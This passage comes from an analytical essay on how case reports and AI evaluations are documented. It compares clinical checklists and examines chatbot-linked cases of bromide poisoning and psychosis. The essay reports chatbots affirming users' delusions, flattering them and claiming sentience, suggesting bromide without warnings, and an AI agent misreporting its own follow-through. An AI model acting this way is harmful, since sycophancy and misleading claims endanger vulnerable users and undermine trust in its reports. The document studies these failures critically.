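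Youssef and colleagues found a larger change after the publication of PRICE, a 47-item checklist for case reports on root canal treatment and related dentistry. They scored 19 reports from before PRICE appeared in February 2020 and 19 from afterwards. The mean score rose from 70% to 78%, although compliance fell on 13 items. The raters knew which reports came later, which could have influenced their scoring.

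The mix of journals had also changed. The *Journal of Endodontics*, whose reports already scored above average, supplied 9 of the earlier reports and 15 of the later ones. Individual scores within that journal show a rise from about 73% to 78%, compared with eight points overall. Even this smaller rise is hard to attribute to enforcement, because only the *International Endodontic Journal* had added PRICE to its instructions for authors, and it supplied just one of the 19 later reports. Authors may have read PRICE on their own initiative, or reporting may have been improving anyway.

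### When journals require a completed form

A journal can endorse a checklist with just a sentence in its instructions to authors, or it can refuse to consider a case report unless the author submits a completed checklist. *The reporting requirements of case reports* examined the 50 journals that publish the most case reports. Five required authors to follow CARE, six encouraged it, and 38 gave no guideline for case reports.

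Yang and colleagues examined 139 first drafts submitted to 23 journals that require the checklist. The drafts dated from January 2019 to March 2020 and had not yet been edited or reviewed. Only two covered all 30 items, even though the raters counted inapplicable items as reported. A typical draft covered about 25. The patient's perspective was inadequate or missing in 99% of drafts and the timeline in 66%. Requiring the checklist therefore did not ensure complete reports, but the drafts might have been worse without it. The study had no comparison group of authors who did not have to fill in the checklist. All the drafts went to one company, which also employed the researchers.

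Randomised trials can supply the missing comparison group, but the closest ones concern other kinds of research. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether requiring authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist when they submitted a paper improved compliance with ARRIVE, the guideline for animal studies. It did not, according to *Quality of Reporting in Preclinical Urethral Tissue Engineering Studies*, a systematic review. Evidence from the Nature journals, which introduced their own compulsory checklist, is mixed. The same review cites a study in which overall compliance hardly rose, but *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites findings that ten Nature journals improved relative to others.

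Authors may see the checklist too late, after they have finished writing. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested this idea in another randomised trial. One group of authors received templates with the guideline's items built in, to use throughout the writing, while the other received only advice on which guideline to use. The trial found no reliable evidence that the templates made articles more complete.

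### Complete reports and good reports

A completeness score gives every item the same weight, so a report loses as much for omitting the words "case report" from the title as for omitting the diagnoses that the doctors ruled out. A report could score 97% and still leave out the one fact that would change a reader's conclusion, such as a second drug that the patient was taking. The score also doesn't measure whether the information is true.

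Researchers sometimes treat the completeness of a case report as a measure of its methodological quality. *Acute esophageal necrosis in patients with diabetic ketoacidosis*, a 2026 review of published cases, used a 30-point CARE score to assess the "methodological quality" of the reports, although it also described the score as a measure of completeness. Calvache and colleagues mention a different tool that covers reporting along with how the authors selected the case, how they established the facts, and whether the evidence supports a causal link. A reader needs to consider all four to judge whether to believe a case report.

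Critics object that checklists encourage authors to name a guideline or fill in a form without improving the paper. Some evidence from animal research supports this. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* found that 59% of articles in journals that endorsed guidelines named one, compared with 0.8% in other journals. Yet reporting did not change significantly for most items. Authors in the endorsing journals more often gave the total number of animals, but less often explained how they had randomly assigned animals to groups.

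Completed forms can also be wrong. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches* covered 250 animal studies from 2018, of which 18 claimed to follow ARRIVE and none came close to full compliance. Three publications included a checklist, but the answers did not always match the paper. The researchers concluded that some authors had spent very little time on the form or knew little about animal welfare.

CARE's defenders have a more modest aim than its critics suppose. In the 2013 editorial they described a general framework that balances adequate detail against concise writing, which leaves room for judgement. *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, a philosophical article, adds that a common structure makes it easier to compare the data in different reports. A doctor who collects 30 accounts of the same drug reaction can do more with them if all 30 give the dose and the timing. A common structure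 helps even when some authors are careless, because a reader who knows what should be there can see what is missing. These arguments are a good defence of having a common list, but they give no reason to trust a completed checklist that nobody has verified.

### Lessons for a new checklist

Endorsing a new checklist is therefore unlikely to do much on its own. Requiring authors to submit a completed checklist works better only if someone compares it with the paper. Reports have become markedly more complete in some journals where editors did the checking themselves. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested one way to do this for reports of randomised trials. A researcher used each submitted checklist to find eight core items in the manuscript, then sent the authors specific requests about whatever was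 missing. The study included only 24 manuscripts, too few to establish how well this works in general.

The form should ask for a page number or a copied sentence, which a checker can verify in seconds. Verifying a bare tick takes almost as long as checking a report with no form at all. The form should also have separate answers for "none occurred", "not applicable" and "not known", since Youssef and colleagues found that their panels differed particularly over which items applied.

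Checking is also a reason to keep the list short, since an editor can realistically verify eight items in every submission but probably not 47. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, the protocol for a trial of reminders to reviewers, selected the ten items that were both most important and most poorly reported. That is a sensible way to choose. Most authors in the study by Yang and colleagues reported about 25 of the 30 items, so length was not their main difficulty. They left out the items that took extra effort or might have weakened their case, and a shorter checklist will help only if it keeps those items.

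## Clinical case reports in which a chatbot is a suspected cause

In 2025, doctors began publishing case reports in which they suspected that a chatbot had contributed to a patient's illness. Such a report has to describe both the illness and what the chatbot wrote. The CARE guidelines cover the illness thoroughly but have no item for the chatbot's version or the text of the conversation. In two of the earliest reports, one on bromide poisoning and one on psychosis, the doctors knew very different amounts about the chatbot's role.

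### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and his physical examination was normal. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. The hospital detained him and treated him with risperidone, an antipsychotic.

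His blood tests appeared to show far too much chloride, but the hospital's chloride test also reacts to bromide, a related substance. Bromide was a common ingredient of sedatives in the early twentieth century and can cause psychosis. The doctors ruled out other explanations for the false reading with help from poison specialists. A bromide test later measured 1700 mg/L, more than 230 times the normal upper limit. His psychosis improved over three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after discharge he was still stable without risperidone.

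Once he improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

There is strong evidence that bromide made the patient ill, although the report omits his daily dose. The evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is his own recollection, given while he was recovering from psychosis. The doctors had no chat log and do not say whether he had deleted the conversation or preferred not to share it. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

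Even the case report's account of the advice is ambiguous. It says the patient had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT mentioned cleaning or the doctors were guessing at the purpose. Gizmodo left out the qualification and wrote that ChatGPT had apparently told him the swap was safe, which the case report does not claim.

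### Asking ChatGPT again

Eichenberger and colleagues did not have the patient's conversation log, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. ChatGPT included bromide in its reply and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

This test shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could suggest bromide without a health warning, which makes the patient's story more believable. As the doctors acknowledge, they still can't tell what he read, because his model, wording and earlier messages may all have been different. They also omit their exact prompt, the full reply, the date and the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether bromide appeared in every reply or in one out of twenty.

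The wording matters because the question, as the doctors describe it, could be about chemistry, and bromide is a reasonable answer to give a chemist. The doctors argue, surely correctly, that a medical expert would be very unlikely to suggest sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a salt substitute, but they do not report asking ChatGPT for a salt substitute. A fair comparison would put the same question about diet to the expert and to ChatGPT.

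Journalists who repeated the test got different results. A 404 Media reporter asked ChatGPT "what can chloride be replaced with?" on 7 August 2025 (*Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*). ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide in its first reply, then asked a follow-up question. An Ars Technica reporter tried the free model available at the time (*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*). It first asked about the reporter's goal and listed bromide only for cleaning. The difference could come from the wording, the model or chance, and single examples are not enough to tell which.

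Asking again in a new chat is even less informative when the suspected harm developed over a long conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that single-prompt tests cannot detect gradual deterioration, because each reply may look harmless on its own. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a research assistant who rated conversations noted such a change in GPT-4o, which "would become more and more sycophantic" (flattering and agreeing with the user).

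### The psychosis case

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) were able to read their patient's chat logs for *You're Not Crazy*. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant, and had never had psychosis. She began using GPT-4o after a long period on call without sleep. Some of her requests were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

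During another sleepless night with the chatbot, she became increasingly convinced that he had. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with him. Her delusions resolved on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

The log shows that the grieving woman had pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". Magical realism is a style of fiction in which impossible things happen in an ordinary setting, so she may have been asking for some of the mystical language. ChatGPT had also warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. Without these details, a reader might conclude that ChatGPT had put the idea into her head.

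The log also contains the strongest evidence against the chatbot. Although the chatbot gave warnings, it also produced a long list of her brother's online traces and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". The statement about these tools is a claim about the real world, so a request for a fictional style does not excuse it. As her conviction grew, the chatbot wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

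Pierre and colleagues conclude that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the formation of a patient's delusions. The excerpts from her chats are good evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions. But the doctors also disclose other factors that could have contributed to her psychosis: sleep loss, stimulant use, and a self-described tendency toward magical thinking. The excerpts therefore cannot show that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT.

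Three months later she became psychotic again, in what amounted to an unplanned rechallenge. It was a poor test of the chatbot's role because she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT had also switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that these delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was partly coincidental.

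The order of events before the first episode is also hard to check. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* article, Pierre said that the idea of communicating with the patient's brother "only arose during the night of immersive chatbot use". But the case report mentions her search for an AI version of him before it describes that night. Both accounts could be true if curiosity turned into belief overnight. Readers would need the timestamped messages to find out, but the report quotes only a handful of phrases.

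The doctors do not explain how they chose those phrases. Nor do they mention whether ChatGPT had saved memories from earlier chats, or whether she had set custom instructions, which a user writes once and ChatGPT then applies to every conversation. The table compares the two case reports:

| | Bromide case | Psychosis case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical items reported | Blood results with normal ranges, bromide level, alternative diagnoses, treatment, follow-up at two weeks | Psychiatric and family history, regular drugs with doses, sleep loss, treatment, both hospital stays, competing explanations |
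| AI items reported | Product, two possible versions, the patient's recollection, a summary of the doctors' own test | Model names, excerpts from GPT-4o's replies, parts of the patient's prompts, the chatbot's warnings |
| AI items missing | Chat log, the patient's question, confirmed version; for the doctors' test, the exact prompt, full reply, date and number of attempts | Full text, exact versions, memory, custom instructions, times of messages, how the doctors chose the excerpts, any replies from GPT-5 |

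### Later case reports

A later, more informative report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, June 2026), describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He gave Shah and Morrin the complete transcript of one discussion with ChatGPT-4o that began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department.

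Shah and Morrin's report pairs quoted replies with what the patient was asking about. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT replied that he "might actually be at the frontier of human consciousness right now". They also describe more sensible replies, such as advice to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. They found no request in the transcript for a supportive or flattering style, but acknowledge that he could have made one in another chat they had not seen.

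In the emergency department, the man refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and cited advice from ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin paraphrase this advice without quoting it, although it is the report's most direct link between the chatbot's output and a medical decision. They consider the recreational drugs a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot.

Other case reports give much less detail. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a 41-year-old man who felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his work with AI. He also used cannabis and anabolic steroids. Caldwell and Ho think AI probably worsened his symptoms, partly because he lost sleep working with it, but they name no product and quote no output. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a chatbot encouraged his beliefs or he only lost sleep using one.

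A chat log is of little use to readers if the author does not describe it properly. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers and that someone she liked returned her feelings. The short report does not name the chatbot or quote any of its messages. The girl probably also had a viral infection, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

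Reviews can make this literature look larger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to "35 clinical cases", but its table lists 35 publications, including opinion articles, literature reviews and a 2005 experiment on relationships with computers. The table labels only four of these simply as case reports, including the bromide case, the UCSF psychosis case and *Machine Madness*.

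### The evidence behind news stories

Most people hear about these cases from journalists. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases, most of them from the United States. They classified the main evidence in 61 of the articles:

| Main evidence | Articles |
|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 |
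| Family testimony | 8 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 7 |
| Multiple sources | 4 |
| Police or medical report | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 7 |

News articles therefore often include the chat logs that the bromide report lacked, but not the kind of medical evidence it had. The 34 articles may represent fewer than 34 independent logs, because several articles can cover the same case. Lawsuits featured in at least 42 articles, and Chung and colleagues note that litigation can supply journalists with transcripts. Lawyers have a reason to select the most damaging passages from these transcripts.

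Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half gave no clear information about the person's previous mental health. Most used cautious words such as "alleged", but five stated that the chatbot had caused the harm. Only one of those five relied mainly on chat logs. Chung and colleagues did not independently check any of the events, so their figures describe only how the articles reported them.

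### Calls to collect chat logs

Clinicians increasingly want to see patients' conversations with chatbots. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis appeared to have worsened with chatbot use. Staff had recorded the chatbot as ChatGPT in 15 of these cases. The researchers could count only cases that someone had documented, and they call for studies that follow patients over time and include chat logs.

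Psychiatric News quotes researchers who want clinicians to ask patients routinely about chatbot use, and Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, how often and for what. The doctor and patient may not think to save the conversation, so a doctor who suspects a chatbot is a cause should also ask for a copy straight away, with the patient's consent.

Full logs also let researchers measure how often a behavior occurs, which a few quotations cannot show. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers recruited people who felt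 harmed, and they excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so these percentages describe conversations that had gone badly. Sycophancy might be almost as common in the chats of people who stay well.

Psychiatrists at UCSF plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories in a joint study with Stanford. Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who reported the psychosis case, told López González (*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*) that heavy chatbot use might trigger psychosis, worsen it or simply be a symptom. He compared the last possibility to a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, although the showers do not cause the mania. A case report could help distinguish these possibilities by putting dated messages, sleep, drugs and symptoms on a single timeline. If the patient had stopped sleeping and voiced the delusion before the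 chatbot first encouraged it, the chatbot would be an unlikely trigger, though it could still have made the psychosis worse.

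## Checklists already proposed for AI studies and AI failures

To judge an AI system's part in such a case, readers need to know the prompts and system context, the model version, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the selection process. Several checklists cover some of these. M-CARE adapts the clinical case report to AI models. CHART, GUIDE-LLM and STREAM are for planned studies or tests of language models.

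### M-CARE's 13 sections

Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, proposes a format for reporting what the paper calls behavioural disorders of AI models, such as never asking what an ambiguous instruction means. Jeong separates a model's Core, meaning its trained weights, from its Shell, meaning the instructions, memory and software around it. The last column of this table shows where the format covers sampling settings, the number of attempts or the selection process:

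| Section | What the author records | Settings, attempts or selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Model name, version and provider; system prompt, persona and environment; access method | No |
| 2. Presenting concern | What prompted the investigation | No |
| 3. Clinical summary | The events in order | No |
| 4. Observation context | Environment, duration, method and strength of evidence | Attempts and selection would fit under "method", but neither is named |
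| 5. Model history | Earlier cases and known tendencies | No |
| 6. Examination findings | Evidence about the Core, the behaviour, the Shell and the mechanism | No |
| 7. Diagnostic formulation | A name for the condition, with criteria | No |
| 8. Differential diagnosis | Other possible explanations | No |
| 9. Axis assessment | Core, Shell, how well the two agree, and context | "Inference parameters" are one example of context |
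| 10. Treatment considerations | Possible changes to the instructions or the training | No |
| 11. Model perspective | The model's own account | No |
| 12. Prognosis | Whether the behaviour will persist or spread | No |
| 13. Follow-up plan | Further observations or experiments | No |

An author could therefore complete all 13 sections without giving the temperature, the number of runs or the reason for choosing the reported run. A careful author would put the last two in section 4. But clinical case reports often omit even the items that CARE names, so an item that M-CARE only implies will probably be omitted more often. Section 1 covers the system prompt but not the user's messages, so an author could paraphrase them, as the doctors did in the bromide case.

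The format is stronger on interpretation. Authors have to consider other explanations, and section 6 has a separate place for each kind of evidence, so readers can see which kinds are missing. CARE asks for the patient's perspective, although Jeong describes the model's perspective as an addition with no counterpart in CARE. A more important difference is that M-CARE has no section on consent, even though a transcript can contain a user's private messages.

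### The evidence behind the 20 cases

In section 4, the author grades the evidence on a four-level scale. Jeong's own 20 cases are mostly at the lower levels:

| Level | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-reports, anecdotes and unverified reports | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with partial controls | 11 |
| 3 | Controlled experiment that changes one variable, repeated by the same group | 1 |
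| 4 | The same, with replication by another group | 0 |

All eight level 1 cases come from one AI agent, Hazel_OC, which posted analyses of its own behaviour on the social platform Moltbook for about 30 days. In the "Clarification Aversion Syndrome" case, the agent logged 312 instructions from its human partner, 76 of them ambiguous. It asked no clarifying questions about these and interpreted 54% of them correctly. After a procedure for asking was added to its instructions, no work had to be redone for ten days.

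The agent supplied these figures itself, and two others of the eight cases give reason to doubt its record-keeping. In one, it reported promising to act 94% of the time and following through 31% of the time. In the other, it sounded equally confident whether or not it was making things up. Jeong acknowledges that the agent's self-knowledge is uncertain and that its human partner may have helped to design the observations. The summary of the clarification case also names only the agent, without the model or version that section 1 requires.

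Some of the level 2 grades are generous. Jeong gave one to the case of OpenAI withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with false statements. Jeong's source was the company's public communications, which do not really meet the level 2 standard of structured observation with partial controls.

The level 3 case is much better evidence. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate with or betray the other. In ten matches without special instructions, both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. In ten more, one copy was told "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other was told to play defensively. The copies then usually betrayed each other, although neither instruction mentioned betrayal. Readers learn the model, the instructions and the number of matches,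 but the main account omits the temperature.

Jeong then compared five games on an index of how strongly instructions changed behaviour. The index is harder to check because Jeong rescaled the measured changes without giving a rule. A change of 0.22 became 0.58 in Avalon, a game of hidden roles, but 0.35 in the word game Codenames, and a change of 0.24 in chess became 0.10. Jeong advises readers to trust only the ranking of the games, but the ranking also depends on the rescaling.

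### Whether to name a syndrome

Section 7 requires a name for the condition, and most of the 20 cases were given new ones, such as "Context Anosognosia" or "Cogitative Cascade". A name helps others search for similar cases. Jeong also groups the conditions by cause, because the cause determines the remedy. If a model invents facts because its system prompt pressures it to answer, someone can rewrite the prompt. If it learned the errors in training, a new prompt may not help.

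Jeong warns that the categories are "a working hypothesis" and that the psychiatric terms are only analogies. Jeong also concedes that four of the conditions Hazel_OC reported might be aspects of a single pattern. The case summaries also suggest this, because the same measurement, a half-life of 4.7 turns for the reliability of the agent's confidence, appears under both "Context Anosognosia" and "Calibration Decay".

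Other names refer to very small effects. In the "Muzzle Effect", the share of a model's utterances that were about governance fell from 16.8% to 15.7% after researchers told it to act as a merchant. The summary gives no margin of error for this difference.

The causes are even less certain. Jeong attributes seven conditions to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its replies. In the clarification case, this explanation came from the agent's own output. Testing it would require comparing the model with a version trained without RLHF.

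M-CARE's warnings are sensible, but a memorable name will spread more widely than the paragraph that qualifies it. Authors should describe the behaviour in plain words and name it only after other groups have seen it in other models. The first report of AIDS, for example, described pneumonia in five men without naming a syndrome.

### CHART

*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist for studies in which researchers put health questions to a chatbot and evaluate the answers. The Collaborative consulted far more people than the developers of the other checklists did. It invited 1,043 people to a Delphi process, and 531 took part in both rounds, rating 140 candidate items. A panel of 48 then agreed on 12 items with 39 subitems.

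Authors must give the name and version identifier of the model and chatbot, with the date of release or last update (3a). They must also provide the study prompts (5b), the date and place of each query (6b), and all of the chatbot's responses (6d). They must state whether they entered the prompts in separate chat sessions (6c), how they determined the sample size (8), and whether they evaluated the reproducibility of the responses (9a). An accompanying diagram has spaces for the number of prompts, sessions, and repeated queries.

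If the doctors in the bromide case had followed CHART when they asked ChatGPT about chloride, readers would have the exact question, the date and the full reply, but not the sampling settings. CHART requires "parameters" only for new or modified models (4c), so researchers who test an ordinary chatbot can complete the checklist without mentioning temperature. CHART also has no item for the system prompt.

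### GUIDE-LLM

GUIDE-LLM is a reporting checklist for behavioural and social scientists who use language models in their research. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. About 80 experts took part in two Delphi rounds, and each of the 14 items won more than two-thirds of the votes, according to LMU Munich's announcement, *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026).

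Most of the relevant items in version 1.1 of *GUIDE-LLM* are about the model and its input:

- B.1: the provider, exact version and date of access, with a warning against labels like "ChatGPT"
- B.2: the means of access, such as a website or API, and whether the prompts formed one conversation or separate calls
- B.3: temperature, seed (a number that fixes the random draws), reasoning effort, number of runs and other settings
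- B.4: additions such as web search and tools
- B.5: whether the model could remember earlier conversations
- C.1: the exact prompts, including how the researchers refined them
- C.2: system-wide instructions

Two further items concern selection. Under E.1, researchers explain how they chose the outputs that people checked. Under E.2, which is mainly about cleaning up data, they report how they selected outputs if the model generated several. Conversation transcripts are optional, which is reasonable for a study that used a model to label 10,000 survey answers, but a report of an AI failure is of little use without the transcript.

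### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for model reports, the documents that AI companies publish about new models. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmark tests of knowledge that could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. The lead authors drafted the criteria and revised them after comments from 23 experts, without a Delphi vote. A company earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement on a criterion and a full point for meeting a stricter one.

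At a minimum, the company must state which version it tested and whether it is identical to the released one (3(i)). It must also disclose which safeguards were active (3(ii)) and describe the prompting, the sampling strategy and any tools (3(iii)). Only full credit requires sampling parameters such as temperature, the number of runs (4(ii)) and, where possible, example prompts.

Criterion 1(iii) comes close to addressing the problem of selectively chosen transcripts. It requires the company to publish a test question with a sample answer and, for full credit, to state whether the example is representative. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Someone who publishes one failure out of 50 could likewise say how it compares with the other 49. But the criterion concerns the difficulty and relevance of the question, so a company could still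 meet it by pairing a typical question with an unusually good or bad answer.

STREAM also requires the information to be in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for details it published elsewhere. This would be a good rule for failure reports too, because people often share a transcript without the thread or appendix that explains it.

### The five disclosures compared

This table shows what each checklist requires, with item numbers in brackets:

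| Disclosure | M-CARE | CHART | GUIDE-LLM | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and system context | System prompt, persona and environment (1); user's messages not named | Study prompts (5b) and separate sessions (6c); system prompt not named | Prompts (C.1), system instructions (C.2), tools (B.4) and memory (B.5) | Description of prompting and tools; example prompts for full credit (3(iii)) |
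| Model version | Name, version and provider (1) | Name, version identifier and release or update date (3a) | Exact version and access date (B.1) | Version tested and whether it matches the released one (3(i)) |
| Sampling settings | An example of context (9) | Not named for unmodified models | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and others (B.3) | Sampling strategy; temperature for full credit (3(iii)) |
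| Number of attempts | Not named | Reason for the sample size (8); repeated queries in the diagram | Number of runs (B.3) | Number of runs for full credit (4(ii)) |
| Selection process | Not named | Not named, but authors provide all responses (6d) | Choice among several outputs (E.2) | For full credit, whether the example question is representative (1(iii)) and how the company chose a subset of questions (2(i)) |

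All four checklists require the model version. They give the least attention to how the author selected the published example, and none has an item devoted to it. CHART largely avoids the problem by requiring studies to report every response, which works for a study of 50 questions but is impractical for a review of 100,000 agent runs. GUIDE-LLM covers selection in the last sentence of an explanatory note.

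The neglect is understandable in checklists for studies, because a study's main result is usually an average over many outputs. A failure transcript, however, is published because it is unusual.

### How much AI papers disclose

The research behind CHART suggests that authors rarely report these details without being asked. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies from an October 2023 literature search. Only one fully described the model version. None comprehensively described the model's characteristics, including temperature, and 36 described none of them. According to the CHART Collaborative, fewer than 40% of the studies reported key details of the questioning, such as the date, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. These studies all predate CHART, so they show the need for a checklist but not whether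 CHART helps.

Computer scientists report some details better, but their papers also have large gaps. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that work in several steps, such as agents with tools. Of these, 75% lacked what it calls randomness controls, meaning seeds, the number of runs or the sampling strategy. In addition, 61% had no record of the steps between the question and the answer, which are often the main evidence when an agent fails.

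Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the set-up of 20 evaluations from the papers and their appendices alone, and report that they succeeded with two. Even that count may be too high, because success required a full specification of the model, prompts and sampling settings, among other things, and their table lists no paper that fully specified any of these three.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores 12 well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of disclosure: the benchmark, the software around the model, the inference settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The work began when the researchers found two reports with scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same benchmark, and could not tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

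The mean score was 0.38 out of 1 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment. One auditor did all the scoring, and some of the decisions are debatable. For example, the AgentBench paper received 1 for inference settings and the SWE-bench paper received 0.5, although they disclosed much the same information. The auditor found omissions but no false statements.

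Company reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM. Every report included some useful details that the others lacked, but all were weaker on examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions, such as how the company prompted the model. Readers of a failure transcript need the same kinds of information.

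### Why checklists for planned studies fit chance observations badly

Most of these omissions were avoidable, because the researchers chose the model and settings themselves and could have filled in a checklist as they worked, as *How to use GUIDE-LLM* advises. Someone who comes across a failure by chance can't do this. When a chatbot tells a user to eat something poisonous, the conversation is already under way, and the user may have no way to find out the temperature setting or the system prompt.

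GUIDE-LLM tells authors to write "N/A" for an item that does not apply. A chatbot's temperature setting is still relevant to a failure when the user cannot find it out, so here too the form needs a separate "not known" answer.

Some items don't apply to a failure observed by chance. CHART includes items on how the prompts were developed, how the sample size was determined and where readers can find the protocol. A user who came across a failure while asking for help with dinner had no protocol. The number of attempts is also harder to define. In a planned study, it is the number of runs the researchers carried out. For a chance failure, it could be the number of times this user asked the question, the number of chats this user has had, or the number of chats had by everyone who would have posted a similar failure.

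The study checklists also lack items that matter after an incident. CHART covers harmful or misleading responses, but has no item for whether anyone acted on them, what happened to that person or whether the company changed the model. M-CARE is more useful here because it covers the order of events, competing explanations and follow-up.

Authors can avoid part of the difficulty by reporting the incident separately from any later tests. The incident needs a case report, with "not known" entered where necessary. The tests are a small planned study, so the author can record the version, settings and number of runs from the start. In the bromide case, the patient's conversation belonged in the case report, and the doctors' own question to ChatGPT belonged with the tests.

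Software could also record the details before anyone knows they will matter. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent tools save a file at the end of each run. Their template for this file includes the model, temperature, run date and number of attempts per task. People who run their own agents could adopt this now, but users of a chat app would depend on the company to include the same information in exported conversations.

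## Reporting the full prompt, system context and human help

An author who reports an AI failure should publish the model's whole input word for word, or state what is missing and why. That input includes the system prompt and the user's messages, and can also include web pages the software fetched or a hint from a researcher.

### What reviewers expect

Even specialists do not all insist on the exact wording. For Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, 105 people who had reviewed papers for three leading software engineering conferences answered a questionnaire on prompts. The researchers analysed 89 of the responses and compared them with 286 papers from the same conferences:

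| Detail | Reviewers who call it essential | Papers that fully report it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 98% | 92% |
| Description of the prompt and its structure | 88% | 66% |
| Exact version of the model | 82% | 16% |
| Exact wording of the prompt | 69% | 58% |
| Prompting techniques, such as worked examples | 62% | 62% |
| How the choice of prompt might have affected the results | 61% | 22% |
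| Reasons for the wording | 55% | 51% |

Only 29% thought it essential to explain how the authors had refined the prompt. That history matters more in a failure report, because each discarded draft of the prompt was also an attempt.

The reviewers who would accept a description of the prompt instead of its exact wording set too low a standard for a failure report. "We asked the model to manage a small business" could be a fair description of a prompt that also contained the sentence "Do whatever it takes to make a profit." Korn and colleagues suspect that authors cut their prompts because of page limits, but an online appendix has no such limit.

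Reviewers with a strong interest in prompting may have been more likely to reply, so the typical reviewer may care less than these figures suggest. The questionnaire also had no separate questions about system prompts, memory or tools, which make up much of the input to a commercial chatbot.

### What to record

The author should copy the whole system prompt and give its date, because a company can change it without changing the model. As Elon Musk's company xAI revised the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, The New York Times repeatedly asked Grok the same political questions. According to The Decoder, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July 2025, mostly because of short instructions such as "be politically incorrect". If someone posts one of those answers without the instruction, Grok appears to have given the opinion without any such instruction.

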